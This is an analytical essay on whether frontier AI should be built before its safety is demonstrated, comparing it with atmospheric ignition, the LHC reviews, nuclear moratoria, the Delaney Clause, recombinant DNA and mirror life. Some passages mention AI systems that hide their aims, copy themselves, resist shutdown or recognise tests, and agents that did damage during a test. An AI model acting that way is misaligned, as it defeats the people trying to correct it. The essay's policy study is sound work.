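If Decina had stayed at home, those children would not have been hit. An AI developer can't be as confident that abstaining would prevent a disaster, because a rival may build a similar system, and a less careful rival may build a riskier one. This is the best reply to the argument against building, at least when the argument is addressed to a single company.

If a less careful rival will build anyway, whether a careful developer reduces the risk by building depends on how that affects the rival. Suppose the careful developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the rival's has a 30% chance and will certainly exist if the careful developer abstains. If the careful developer builds first and somehow prevents the rival from building, the risk falls from 30% to 10%. If both build and their failures are independent, the risk rises to 37%, unless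 the careful developer's example or tools make the rival's system safer. They would have to bring the rival's risk below about 22% for the total to fall below 30%. A developer therefore cannot justify building just by being safer than its rivals, because it also has to prevent them from building or make their systems sufficiently safer.

Yudkowsky's "pivotal" task was meant to stop other AI developers, whereas Amodei relies mainly on changing them through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that Anthropic's safety practices attract job candidates, and that other companies become much more interested in the same practices when candidates cite them as a reason for choosing Anthropic. He also thinks carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. But he acknowledges that a leading company accelerates the whole field, and that a company can have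 some influence on others' practices without being in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is inducing its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are inadequate.

Amodei's account describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how far rivals' risks have fallen or how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive. Those figures would settle the question, but developers have no accepted way to measure them. Every company can also think of itself as the careful one. If they all do, each will build because the others are building, and the risk will rise despite the reasoning's aim of reducing it.

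This reply weakens the rule for one company acting alone, but if every developer had to halt, no rival would be left to take over. Opponents of a general halt must therefore also claim that nobody could enforce it. *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, all then at OpenAI, makes this claim. It argues that because the benefits are tremendous, costs are falling and more and more groups are building AI, stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. It concludes, "So we have to get it right", but this does not show that anyone can. If the paper is right about enforcement, governments cannot have a duty to stop everyone, though they could still have a duty to stop the developers within their reach.

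### The companies that say they would stop

The leaders of two frontier AI companies have accepted some form of the claim that an AI system should not be built if it cannot meet a safety standard. In November 2026, Amodei gave three reasons for not stopping or pausing AI development: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe building is possible. About the third reason, he added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

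Later that month Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote for OpenAI that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future. They said every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. This goes further than OpenAI's position a year earlier. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) quotes the company as saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. A company could follow that earlier position and still build such a system for testing or its own research.

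Amodei's promise is weaker than the rule in the argument against building. The rule forbids building until someone has demonstrated safety, but Anthropic would stop only when it came to believe that safe building was impossible. If nobody has shown either that a system is safe or that it can't be made safe, the rule would forbid building it, while Amodei's promise would let Anthropic continue. The difference matters because developers are close to this position now.

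Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find out if it could not build AI safely. Amodei does not name a test result that would change his mind or a date by which he would expect one. A promise like this is hard to check from outside, and a company with a lot of money at stake could keep finding reasons to think a solution was near. Anthropic's delay of its next model shows that it will sometimes slow down when its safeguards are inadequate. The delay is weaker evidence that the company would ever conclude that adequate safeguards were impossible.

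OpenAI's proposed capability cap comes closer to the rule because developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards first. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman do not say who would verify compliance or what would happen if a lab broke the rules. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

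Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. If Amodei said yes, his objection to stopping would be competition, which an enforceable agreement could address. If he said no, he would be relying on the benefits of AI or on his belief that companies can build it safely, and would need to defend that position more fully.

### Safety measures that might increase the harm

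Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that the compromise of building the system anyway and making it as safe as possible could be worse than doing nothing. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet off the ground, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

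Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly suffer a serious safety failure, for example one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

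It follows that people should not provide AI safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle in which anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to give up.

Even if failure is not certain, as an optimist would argue, a modest improvement in safety may not reduce expected deaths. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI fails early and kills 10,000 people, after which everyone stops building it. With the measure, AI either never fails or fails later and kills 1 million. The measure reduces expected deaths only if the chance of the later failure is below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so much, because safety measures depend on fallible people and have to be precise, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without being precise. Even if AI helped improve safety as fast as it became more dangerous, a brief lapse would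 do more harm the later it came.

My example assumes that people stop after the early failure, and the argument is much weaker without that assumption. If developers carried on, the larger disaster might happen anyway, and the safety measure would at least have prevented the smaller one. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city. If nobody can protect the town or the city, it is still right to save the village, although this makes the first successful attack larger. They reply that the later disasters may not be certain, and that an attack on the village might lead the town to protect itself. That is possible, but their reply makes the case against safety measures depend on how people would respond to an early accident.

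They also accept that the argument might not apply to some measures. Handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so she might be better off even though she climbed higher. An AI safeguard might be worthwhile for the same reason if it made failures both rarer and less damaging.

The argument does not count against halting, because a halt does not make AI more powerful when it first fails. If the other premises are true, they are a reason to stop as early as possible, and Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow. A temporary pause is a harder case, because if developers spend it on safety work and then resume, that work could let them build a more powerful system before the first failure. Whether the pause helped would then depend on whether they had made that failure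 avoidable or only postponed it.

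## The charge that such a bar would have forbidden every past technology

People used fire, cars, aeroplanes and vaccines before anyone could show that they were safe, and hardly anyone now thinks that was a mistake. Critics of strict safety standards argue that a standard that would have forbidden all of these technologies is flawed, so failing to meet it is no reason to stop building AI.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge in a 2023 manifesto for his firm, a16z. He wrote that the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for caution before the evidence of harm is complete, "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* argues that almost every invention, from the wheel to the aeroplane, has had unforeseen consequences, many of them harmful. A rule against doing anything that might conceivably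 cause harm would therefore permit hardly anything. Such a rule would also prevent good surprises, such as the discovery of penicillin, which came about through Alexander Fleming's carelessness.

The bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris attacked the precautionary principle in *Nature* in 1999. Spiked's *Taking the debate to Europe* (2004) quotes the version they criticised, under which a threat of serious or irreversible harm calls for "precautionary measures that prevent the possibility of harm". Nobody can rule out every possible harm from something new. Much of the evidence about its harms comes from using it, so a rule this strict forbids the use that would supply that evidence.

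### Safety through trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky turned this point into a general theory of safety, most fully in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He thought societies mostly become safer through trial and error, in which people accept small dangers, see what goes wrong and correct it. He contrasted this with "trial without error", the demand that nobody introduce a technology until its makers have solved the problems it will create. In a letter titled *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky 1979), written just after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he denied that the accident refuted his view that taking no risks is the greatest risk.

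A ban can also lead people to use something worse. Contemporary Thinkers, a website that summarises Wildavsky's work, gives his example of a very slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If a government bans it, manufacturers may replace it with one they know much less about. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, describes its thesis as the claim that the modern state's pursuit of safety makes life more hazardous.

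Aviation supports Wildavsky's argument. The Wright brothers could not have met today's billion-hour standard for airliners, which came after decades of crashes and investigations. If a regulator had imposed it in 1903, nobody would have gained the experience that later engineers needed to meet it. A standard that is reasonable for a mature technology can therefore be a bad requirement for starting to develop one.

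But this kind of learning can continue only if each error leaves people who can investigate it and act on the findings. An early plane crash killed the people on board and perhaps a few on the ground, but investigators could examine the wreckage and other engineers could use what they found. Wildavsky himself agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought learning to recover from errors was usually the better strategy. He argued for accepting small dangers because doing so helps people avoid big ones, and that argument doesn't support running a trial whose first error might be the biggest possible.

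Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They think assessing risk in advance is poorly suited to AI because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They also expect dangerous systems to fail while the stakes are low. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions.

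Self-driving cars support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, and Waymo pulled ahead. Regulators could respond because a car crash is visible and easy to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently, since researchers still disagree about which harms the recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act.

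### Flat and scaled standards

Quiggin (2023), an economist replying to Andreessen, pointed out that people interpret the precautionary principle in many ways, from "look before you leap" to an absurd ban on action. Whether the charge about past technologies succeeds depends on which rule the critic has in mind. It could be a flat standard, which demands the same thing of every activity, such as proof that it will do no harm, or a scaled standard, which becomes stricter as the possible loss grows.

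The flat standard that critics describe appears in real documents. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein collects examples in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature suggests that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists, calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Neither passage distinguishes between threats by how many people they could harm.

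Some demands made of AI are also absolute. Hunt's objection that alignment solutions will never be airtight would apply equally to aeroplanes, as would Altman's remark about gambling with humanity if taken literally. The charge succeeds against these demands but has much less force against Yudkowsky's 50% bar.

The scaled standard needs more care than its defenders might expect, because cars would fail it. They kill more than a million people a year worldwide, which exceeds both the worked example's limit of ten expected deaths a year and the looser limit of 1,000. Dividing by the size of the accident does not help, because car accidents are small but very frequent.

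A defender can avoid this result by applying the strict limit only to disasters from which humanity could not recover, and weighing smaller harms against benefits in the usual way. Coral's concession about less important software supports a similar distinction.

### Fire, cars, aeroplanes and vaccines

The worst a single fire could credibly do was destroy a town or a forest. That was terrible for the people there, but people elsewhere survived and could rebuild and learn to keep buildings apart. A limit on unrecoverable disasters would therefore not have forbidden the use of fire.

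Before they ever lit a campfire, early humans had good evidence that it would not burn the whole world, even though they had no theory of combustion. Lightning had been starting fires for as long as there had been forests, and those fires had gone out.

A car crash kills the people in a few vehicles and perhaps some bystanders, and an early aeroplane crash did not kill many more. After either accident, people can still change the design or ground the fleet. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people did not hold car manufacturers responsible for safety in the first decades of motoring. That may have led to many deaths, but society survived the mistake and so could correct it later.

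Vaccines are a slightly harder case, because a contaminated batch could injure everyone who received it before doctors noticed the problem. The worst failure therefore depends on how many people are vaccinated at once. Giving a new vaccine to a few volunteers, and then to larger groups, limits how many people the first failure can harm. A scaled standard would have permitted this but might have forbidden vaccinating the whole world on the first day. Like fire, the first smallpox vaccine also had a natural precedent, because milkmaids had long caught cowpox, the infection it used, without serious harm.

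All four technologies therefore meet a standard that limits the risk of unrecoverable disaster, but not one that requires proof of no harm, because all of them have killed people.

Encryption is a more recent example. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, because it feared that criminals would communicate in secret. Courts and later administrations removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also describe the early internet, when worms did billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Engineers repaired and improved the systems. In both cases the feared or actual harm was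 serious but recoverable, so a scaled standard would have let the technology go ahead.

A scaled standard can still be too lenient if it covers only sudden accidents. CFCs, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damaged the ozone layer gradually and worldwide, though no single leak would have looked like a catastrophe. The standard must also cover accumulated harm, especially where the damage appears only after the technology is in wide use.

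### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The scaled standard would be little better than a ban if every technology with a huge imagined loss failed it, but physicists have claimed to meet a standard of this kind at least twice.

Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, one of the project's leading physicists, never believed this would happen. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that he found unjustified assumptions in Edward Teller's calculations. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later gave a fuller analysis in a 1946 report, LA-602.

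They argued that fusion can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. But hot electrons radiate energy away, and air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes. LA-602's summary, part of which appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that the losses always exceed the gains. Where the three physicists did not know a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition more likely. They assumed, for example, that every reaction between nitrogen nuclei released as much energy as the most energetic one that seemed possible.

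Even on these assumptions, the energy losses at the most dangerous temperature were about 1.6 times the gains. That margin is small, but the report estimates that a bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to this temperature. By its figures, this would require fully consuming more than 1,000 tonnes of fissile material, whereas the bomb tested in 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Hydrogen bombs might come closer, but the report adds that in a large enough volume of hot air, electrons would lose further energy in collisions with light, which would quench the reaction.

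LA-602 is less impressive as an example of good procedure. It dates from a year after the first test, although some of the calculations were older. It remained classified until 1973, so outsiders could not check it. LA-602 acknowledges that its argument is complex and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations, and it recommends further work. In 1979, the Livermore physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that no explosion could set off a spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. Igniting the oceans would require about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

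A figure of 3 in a million later circulated as the chance, as judged before the first test, that it would cause disaster. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, more than either limit in the worked example allows. Bethe's grounds for thinking the reaction could not happen at all were a much better reason to go ahead than a probability of this size.

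### The collider reviews

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised a similar fear. People worried that its collisions might produce microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth, or the killer strangelets feared in earlier experiments. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which a safety group produced shortly before the machine started, relied mainly on the fact that similar collisions had already happened many times in nature.

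About 10¹⁷ proton collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over the life of the experiments. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck it with at least as much energy as those collisions, which is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes there.

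If a billion programmes had caused no harm, the rule of three would put the risk of each one below about 3 in a billion, with 95% confidence. The review's figures imply that a programme lasts around ten years, so the yearly risk would be less than 0.3 in a billion, which is within the worked example's limit of 1.25 in a billion a year.

One of the calculation's two assumptions is that our survival is fair evidence, which is doubtful because nobody would be here to record the opposite result. Evidence from other stars largely solves this problem, because astronomers would have noticed if those stars were being destroyed. Counting all the stars in the visible universe, Ellis and colleagues put the number of natural programmes at about 10³¹. The evidence from stars does not help with another hypothetical danger, a bubble of altered vacuum that destroys everything it reaches, because no observer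 would survive to see one arrive.

The calculation also assumes that cosmic-ray collisions are similar enough to collider collisions. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any new particle would move fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas the LHC's beams collide head-on, so its products could be slow enough to remain inside the planet. Ellis and colleagues therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, electrically neutral black hole. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, these stars would have been destroyed long before they reached their observed ages.

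The review compares the chance of making a strangelet in such hot collisions to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace. Results from an earlier collider at Brookhaven, in New York, were consistent with this. The LHC's scientists could test it again with their first thousand heavy-ion collisions, before the machine had run most of its experiments.

A legal analysis of the dispute, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), points out that CERN's safety argument had changed. A 2003 review had relied on black holes evaporating almost immediately, which most physicists expected but no experiment had confirmed. The 2008 review relied mostly on cosmic rays and concluded that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", a considerably stronger claim than the technical paper behind it had made. Four of the review's five authors worked at CERN, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written that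 paper, so the review lacked the independence that Kent had asked for.

The change of argument is a reason to distrust the first review's confidence, but not necessarily its conclusion. The two arguments rely on different physics, so if black holes turned out not to evaporate, the old age of neutron stars would still be evidence that the LHC could not make dangerous ones. Having both arguments gives better protection than having several safeguards that might all fail for the same reason.

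In both cases, physicists could use well-tested theories to calculate how far the experiment was from disaster, and for the LHC they also had billions of years of natural trials. Developers of an advanced AI system have neither such theories nor such trials, and the system, unlike a nucleus, might recognise that it is being tested. These examples show that a developer can meet a severe standard when the right evidence exists. The physicists concluded that the disaster would not happen, so neither case is a precedent for knowingly accepting a 6% risk, or even a risk of one in a million.

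### Whether an AI failure would be unrecoverable

A critic can accept the scaled standard and still deny that AI belongs in the strictest class. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also say nobody can calculate a meaningful probability of AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events and no precise model.

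The comparison is useful, but it doesn't support continuing development in the meantime. Astronomers could keep measuring the asteroid without bringing it any closer, whereas AI developers are making more capable systems while researchers try to find out whether such systems are dangerous. Atmospheric ignition and the collider disasters were also speculative in this sense, and physicists thought they were worth checking. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can show that it is low enough either.

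The scaled standard also faces a version of Pascal's mugging, because people can imagine an unlimited worst case for any technology. A printing press might spread an ideology that leads to a nuclear war. If that possibility put printing in the strictest class, the scaled standard would forbid as much as the flat one.

The way to deal with this is to ask how the disaster would happen and where people could prevent it. For the pamphlet to lead to nuclear war, many people would have to make terrible decisions, and others could try to stop them at each stage. The feared AI disaster involves a system that hides its aims, copies itself or resists being switched off, so it might defeat the people trying to correct it. That is a specific reason to think the loss could be unrecoverable, but it depends on a claim about how future systems would behave, which better evidence might show to be wrong.

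The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) argues that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. It compares AI with banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy, which governments regulate and which can all do enormous damage. Of the three conditions, being hard to contain matters most here, because most new technologies carry unknown risks.

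Narayanan and Kapoor think people could contain an AI failure. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, keep humans in control of important decisions and strengthen the systems that a rogue AI might attack. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several parts of this account. It argues that advanced AI will not spread slowly, and that controlling AI systems would not reduce the risk enough unless they were also aligned.

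Researchers could test parts of this disagreement. They could release AI agents on a large isolated network, with instructions to spread and hide, and see whether defenders can find and remove every copy. Continued success against more capable agents would be evidence that people could recover from an accident, but if defenders began to fail, the case for the strict limit would be stronger. Trial and error also works much better if small failures give warning of large ones. To test whether they do, researchers could use the current generation of models to predict failures in the next, and then count how many serious failures they missed.

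The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. People stopped the agents and the internet survived, so a serious AI failure is not always unrecoverable. But the agents did their damage during a test, which weakens the idea that dangerous behaviour will show up harmlessly before anyone relies on a system. The exercises above carry the same risk. Researchers would learn more about the systems they fear by putting more capable agents on the isolated network, but those agents could also do more damage if they got out.

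## Earlier technologies that failed a safety standard

Some technologies, unlike fire and cars, had to meet a safety standard before anyone could go ahead with them, and failed it. People later relaxed the standard for some of them, but for others it still applies and no one has met it.

### Nuclear power in California

A 1976 California law bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear power plant until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" for permanently disposing of high-level waste exists and that the federal government has approved it. Spent fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years, and when the law passed, power companies were keeping it in pools meant for short-term storage.

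Nobody could meet this standard in 1976, but federal regulators did not conclude that reactor licensing should stop. In 1977 an environmental group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop licensing reactors until it had established that permanent waste disposal was possible. The commission refused because it considered progress towards a disposal site, together with interim storage, good enough.

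Two power companies challenged California's law, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), accepting the state's claim that its purpose was economic. California argued that without a disposal method, nobody could predict what the waste would cost, and reactors might have to close when their storage pools filled up. The Court declined to look for the legislature's true motive. The ruling supports a state's right to make new plants wait for a disposal method, but a moratorium based on safety would have been invalid because only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety.

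The ban still stands, and the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications notes in *AB 2647* (2026) that the Energy Commission has never made the required finding. The federal government was supposed to start taking spent fuel by 1998, but its planned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada ran into technical, legal and managerial trouble. Finland has built a deep repository for its own spent fuel, so the standard can probably be met in principle. California's power companies still cannot meet it alone, because they need federal approval of a disposal method.

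In February 2026 the state legislator Lisa Calderon proposed exempting advanced reactors, which would have effectively ended the moratorium, according to Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026). By April her bill instead proposed a study, Davis Vanguard (2026) reported. The governor signed it on 30 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), keeps the moratorium and gives the Energy Commission until January 2028 to assess nuclear power and recommend changes to the law. Two earlier bills to amend the moratorium died in 2024 and 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB65* (2023) and *CA AB305* (2025).

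In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026), Calderon argued that the state needs reliable clean power and affordable electricity, and that it made its choice fifty years ago in different circumstances. She did not claim that anyone had met the standard. She also complained that state agencies had left nuclear power out of their 2021 models of a clean electricity system because of the moratorium. The ban had therefore made it harder to find out what the state was giving up by keeping it. The new law lets agencies study this.

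The Christian Science Monitor's *Court upholds state A-plant bans* counted seven other states with similar restrictions at the time of the 1983 ruling. New Jersey lifted what it called a "de facto moratorium" in April 2026, and its governor linked the decision to energy prices, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* (2026).

It is hard to know how many plants California's ban prevented. The trial court found in 1980 that the two companies would revive their plans if it struck down the ban and related provisions. But Ralph Cavanagh, one of California's lawyers in the Supreme Court case, says in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no power company in the state has had "the slightest interest" in building more plants at such a cost. If he is right, the standard has lasted partly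 because few companies wanted to build the plants it forbids.

### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. It set no minimum dose and made no allowance for benefits. Pesticide residues in processed food could count as additives, so the clause applied to many chemicals that farmers had used for years.

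The standard became harder to meet as chemists got better at finding traces. In the 1950s they could typically detect a contaminant at a few parts per million, but by the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion and sometimes parts per trillion. A food that seemed free of a pesticide in 1958 might therefore fail thirty years later, although the food had not changed. A kilogram of food containing one part per trillion of benomyl, a common fungicide, still has about 2 trillion molecules of it. Toxicologists were also testing more chemicals on animals and finding more carcinogens.

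The law on raw food, by contrast, let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks. A residue could be legal on raw tomatoes but illegal in tomato paste, where processing had concentrated it. In 1988 the EPA tried to avoid this problem by allowing residues in processed food if they posed only a negligible risk of cancer. According to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, the EPA's policy was also to cancel a pesticide's approval for a raw food if it could not approve the pesticide for the processed version. A strict reading of the clause would therefore affect fresh food as well.

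Opponents of the 1988 policy won in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a case about benomyl and three other pesticides that the EPA had approved before it had evidence that they caused cancer. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), the appeal court held that the clause was clear and mandatory, so the EPA had no discretion once it had found that a pesticide caused cancer. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in February 1993. "We don't have much option on that," an EPA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*). Compliance was slow, and in June 1994 the agency was still answering objections to revoking the approvals (EPA, *Benomyl, Trifluralin, Mancozeb, and Phosmet; Revocation of Certain Food Additive Regulations*, 1994).

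Some critics of the clause did not want a weaker law. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman proposed allowing a one-in-a-million cancer risk but applying that limit to raw food as well. A rule that tolerates some risk can protect people better than a zero-risk rule if it covers more food. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had compared several possible rules for pesticides. One that was not limited to pesticides found in processed food removed more than 93% of the estimated risk from the fungicide benomyl and 98% from maneb, another fungicide. A narrower rule removed 80% of the benomyl risk but only 25% of the maneb risk.

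In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. The Food Quality Protection Act instead requires a "reasonable certainty" that residues in raw and processed food will do no harm. Regulators must add up a person's exposure from food, water and household use, and usually apply an extra safety margin for children. Congress changed the standard because it had decided that tiny risks did not justify banning useful chemicals, not because anyone had shown that the pesticides were harmless. It accepted stricter rules elsewhere in exchange.

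The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a similar clause for colourings to revoke its approval of Red No. 3, which had caused tumours in male rats. The FDA said that the mechanism behind these tumours does not occur in humans, but the law still required a ban. When the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin in 1977, Congress suspended the ban because so many dieters and diabetics relied on it. Scientists concluded only later that saccharin caused tumours in rats through a process that does not affect people.

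### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Because the virus causes tumours in rodents, colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. They wanted the delay to last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to prevent the organisms from spreading, and nobody had yet done either. They set no numerical limit on risk. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

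About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger, but that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines for the scientists it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratories to sealed ones, and banned some work, including cloning genes for potent toxins.

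They also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, no more than 1 in 100 million escaped bacteria could pass on the inserted DNA. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss spent more than a year creating a strain that met this requirement. It needed nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory, and bile salts like those in the gut killed it.

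This limit was much easier to test than a similar limit on AI failures. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate below 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million trials without a failure, and one millilitre of dense culture contains more than enough bacteria for that, about a billion. Researchers could also measure survival without risking the disaster they feared. They still had to assume that their test conditions resembled those outside the laboratory, but they didn't have to worry that the bacteria would recognise a test, as an AI system might.

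The evidence that the danger was small came mostly after the pause. In one set of experiments, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. The mice did not become infected. Other work suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

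The pause on most of the work lasted months rather than decades because containment let scientists continue before they knew how large the risk was, and then let them find out. But most of the people who made these decisions wanted to do the research, and they left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of the controversy is about experiments that might make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work in 2012 but resumed it in 2013.

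In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists with existing funding to stop that work voluntarily. The government wanted to assess the risks and benefits and then base a policy on that assessment, but it did not say how small the risk had to be.

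Experts disagreed about the risk. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated that a laboratory doing such work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year. They put the expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory per year, so even their lowest figure exceeds the looser limit of 1,000 in the worked example. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, calculated from figures for his own laboratory that an accident there would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, an annual risk more than 3 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate.

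The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 without settling this disagreement. Francis Collins, its director, said the pause had affected 21 projects, ten of which the agency had exempted while it was in force. A new framework required a government panel to review proposals for research that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus. The panel would ask whether the benefits justified the risks, whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. Case-by-case review had replaced the general halt, although nobody had shown that the research had become safer.

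The argument continued despite the framework, especially after the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2024 the White House published a stricter policy covering many more pathogens, to take effect a year later. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the replacement was ready, and ended that funding for work in countries such as China and Iran. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy, but missed the deadline in September 2025. As before, funding could resume once officials adopted a policy, even if scientists had not brought the risk below a stated level.

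### Mirror life

Many biological molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who warned about the danger thought making one would take at least ten years.

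In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had worked towards mirror life, warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, might be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and might miss a mirror one. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants, and nobody could recall it.

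The 2024 paper "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" said that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This is very close to the argument against building AI. The paper made no exception for bacteria with built-in safeguards, because a safeguard might fail or somebody might remove it. It asked funders not to support work aimed at making mirror bacteria, but it did not object to mirror-image molecules, which chemists can make without mirror bacteria and which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

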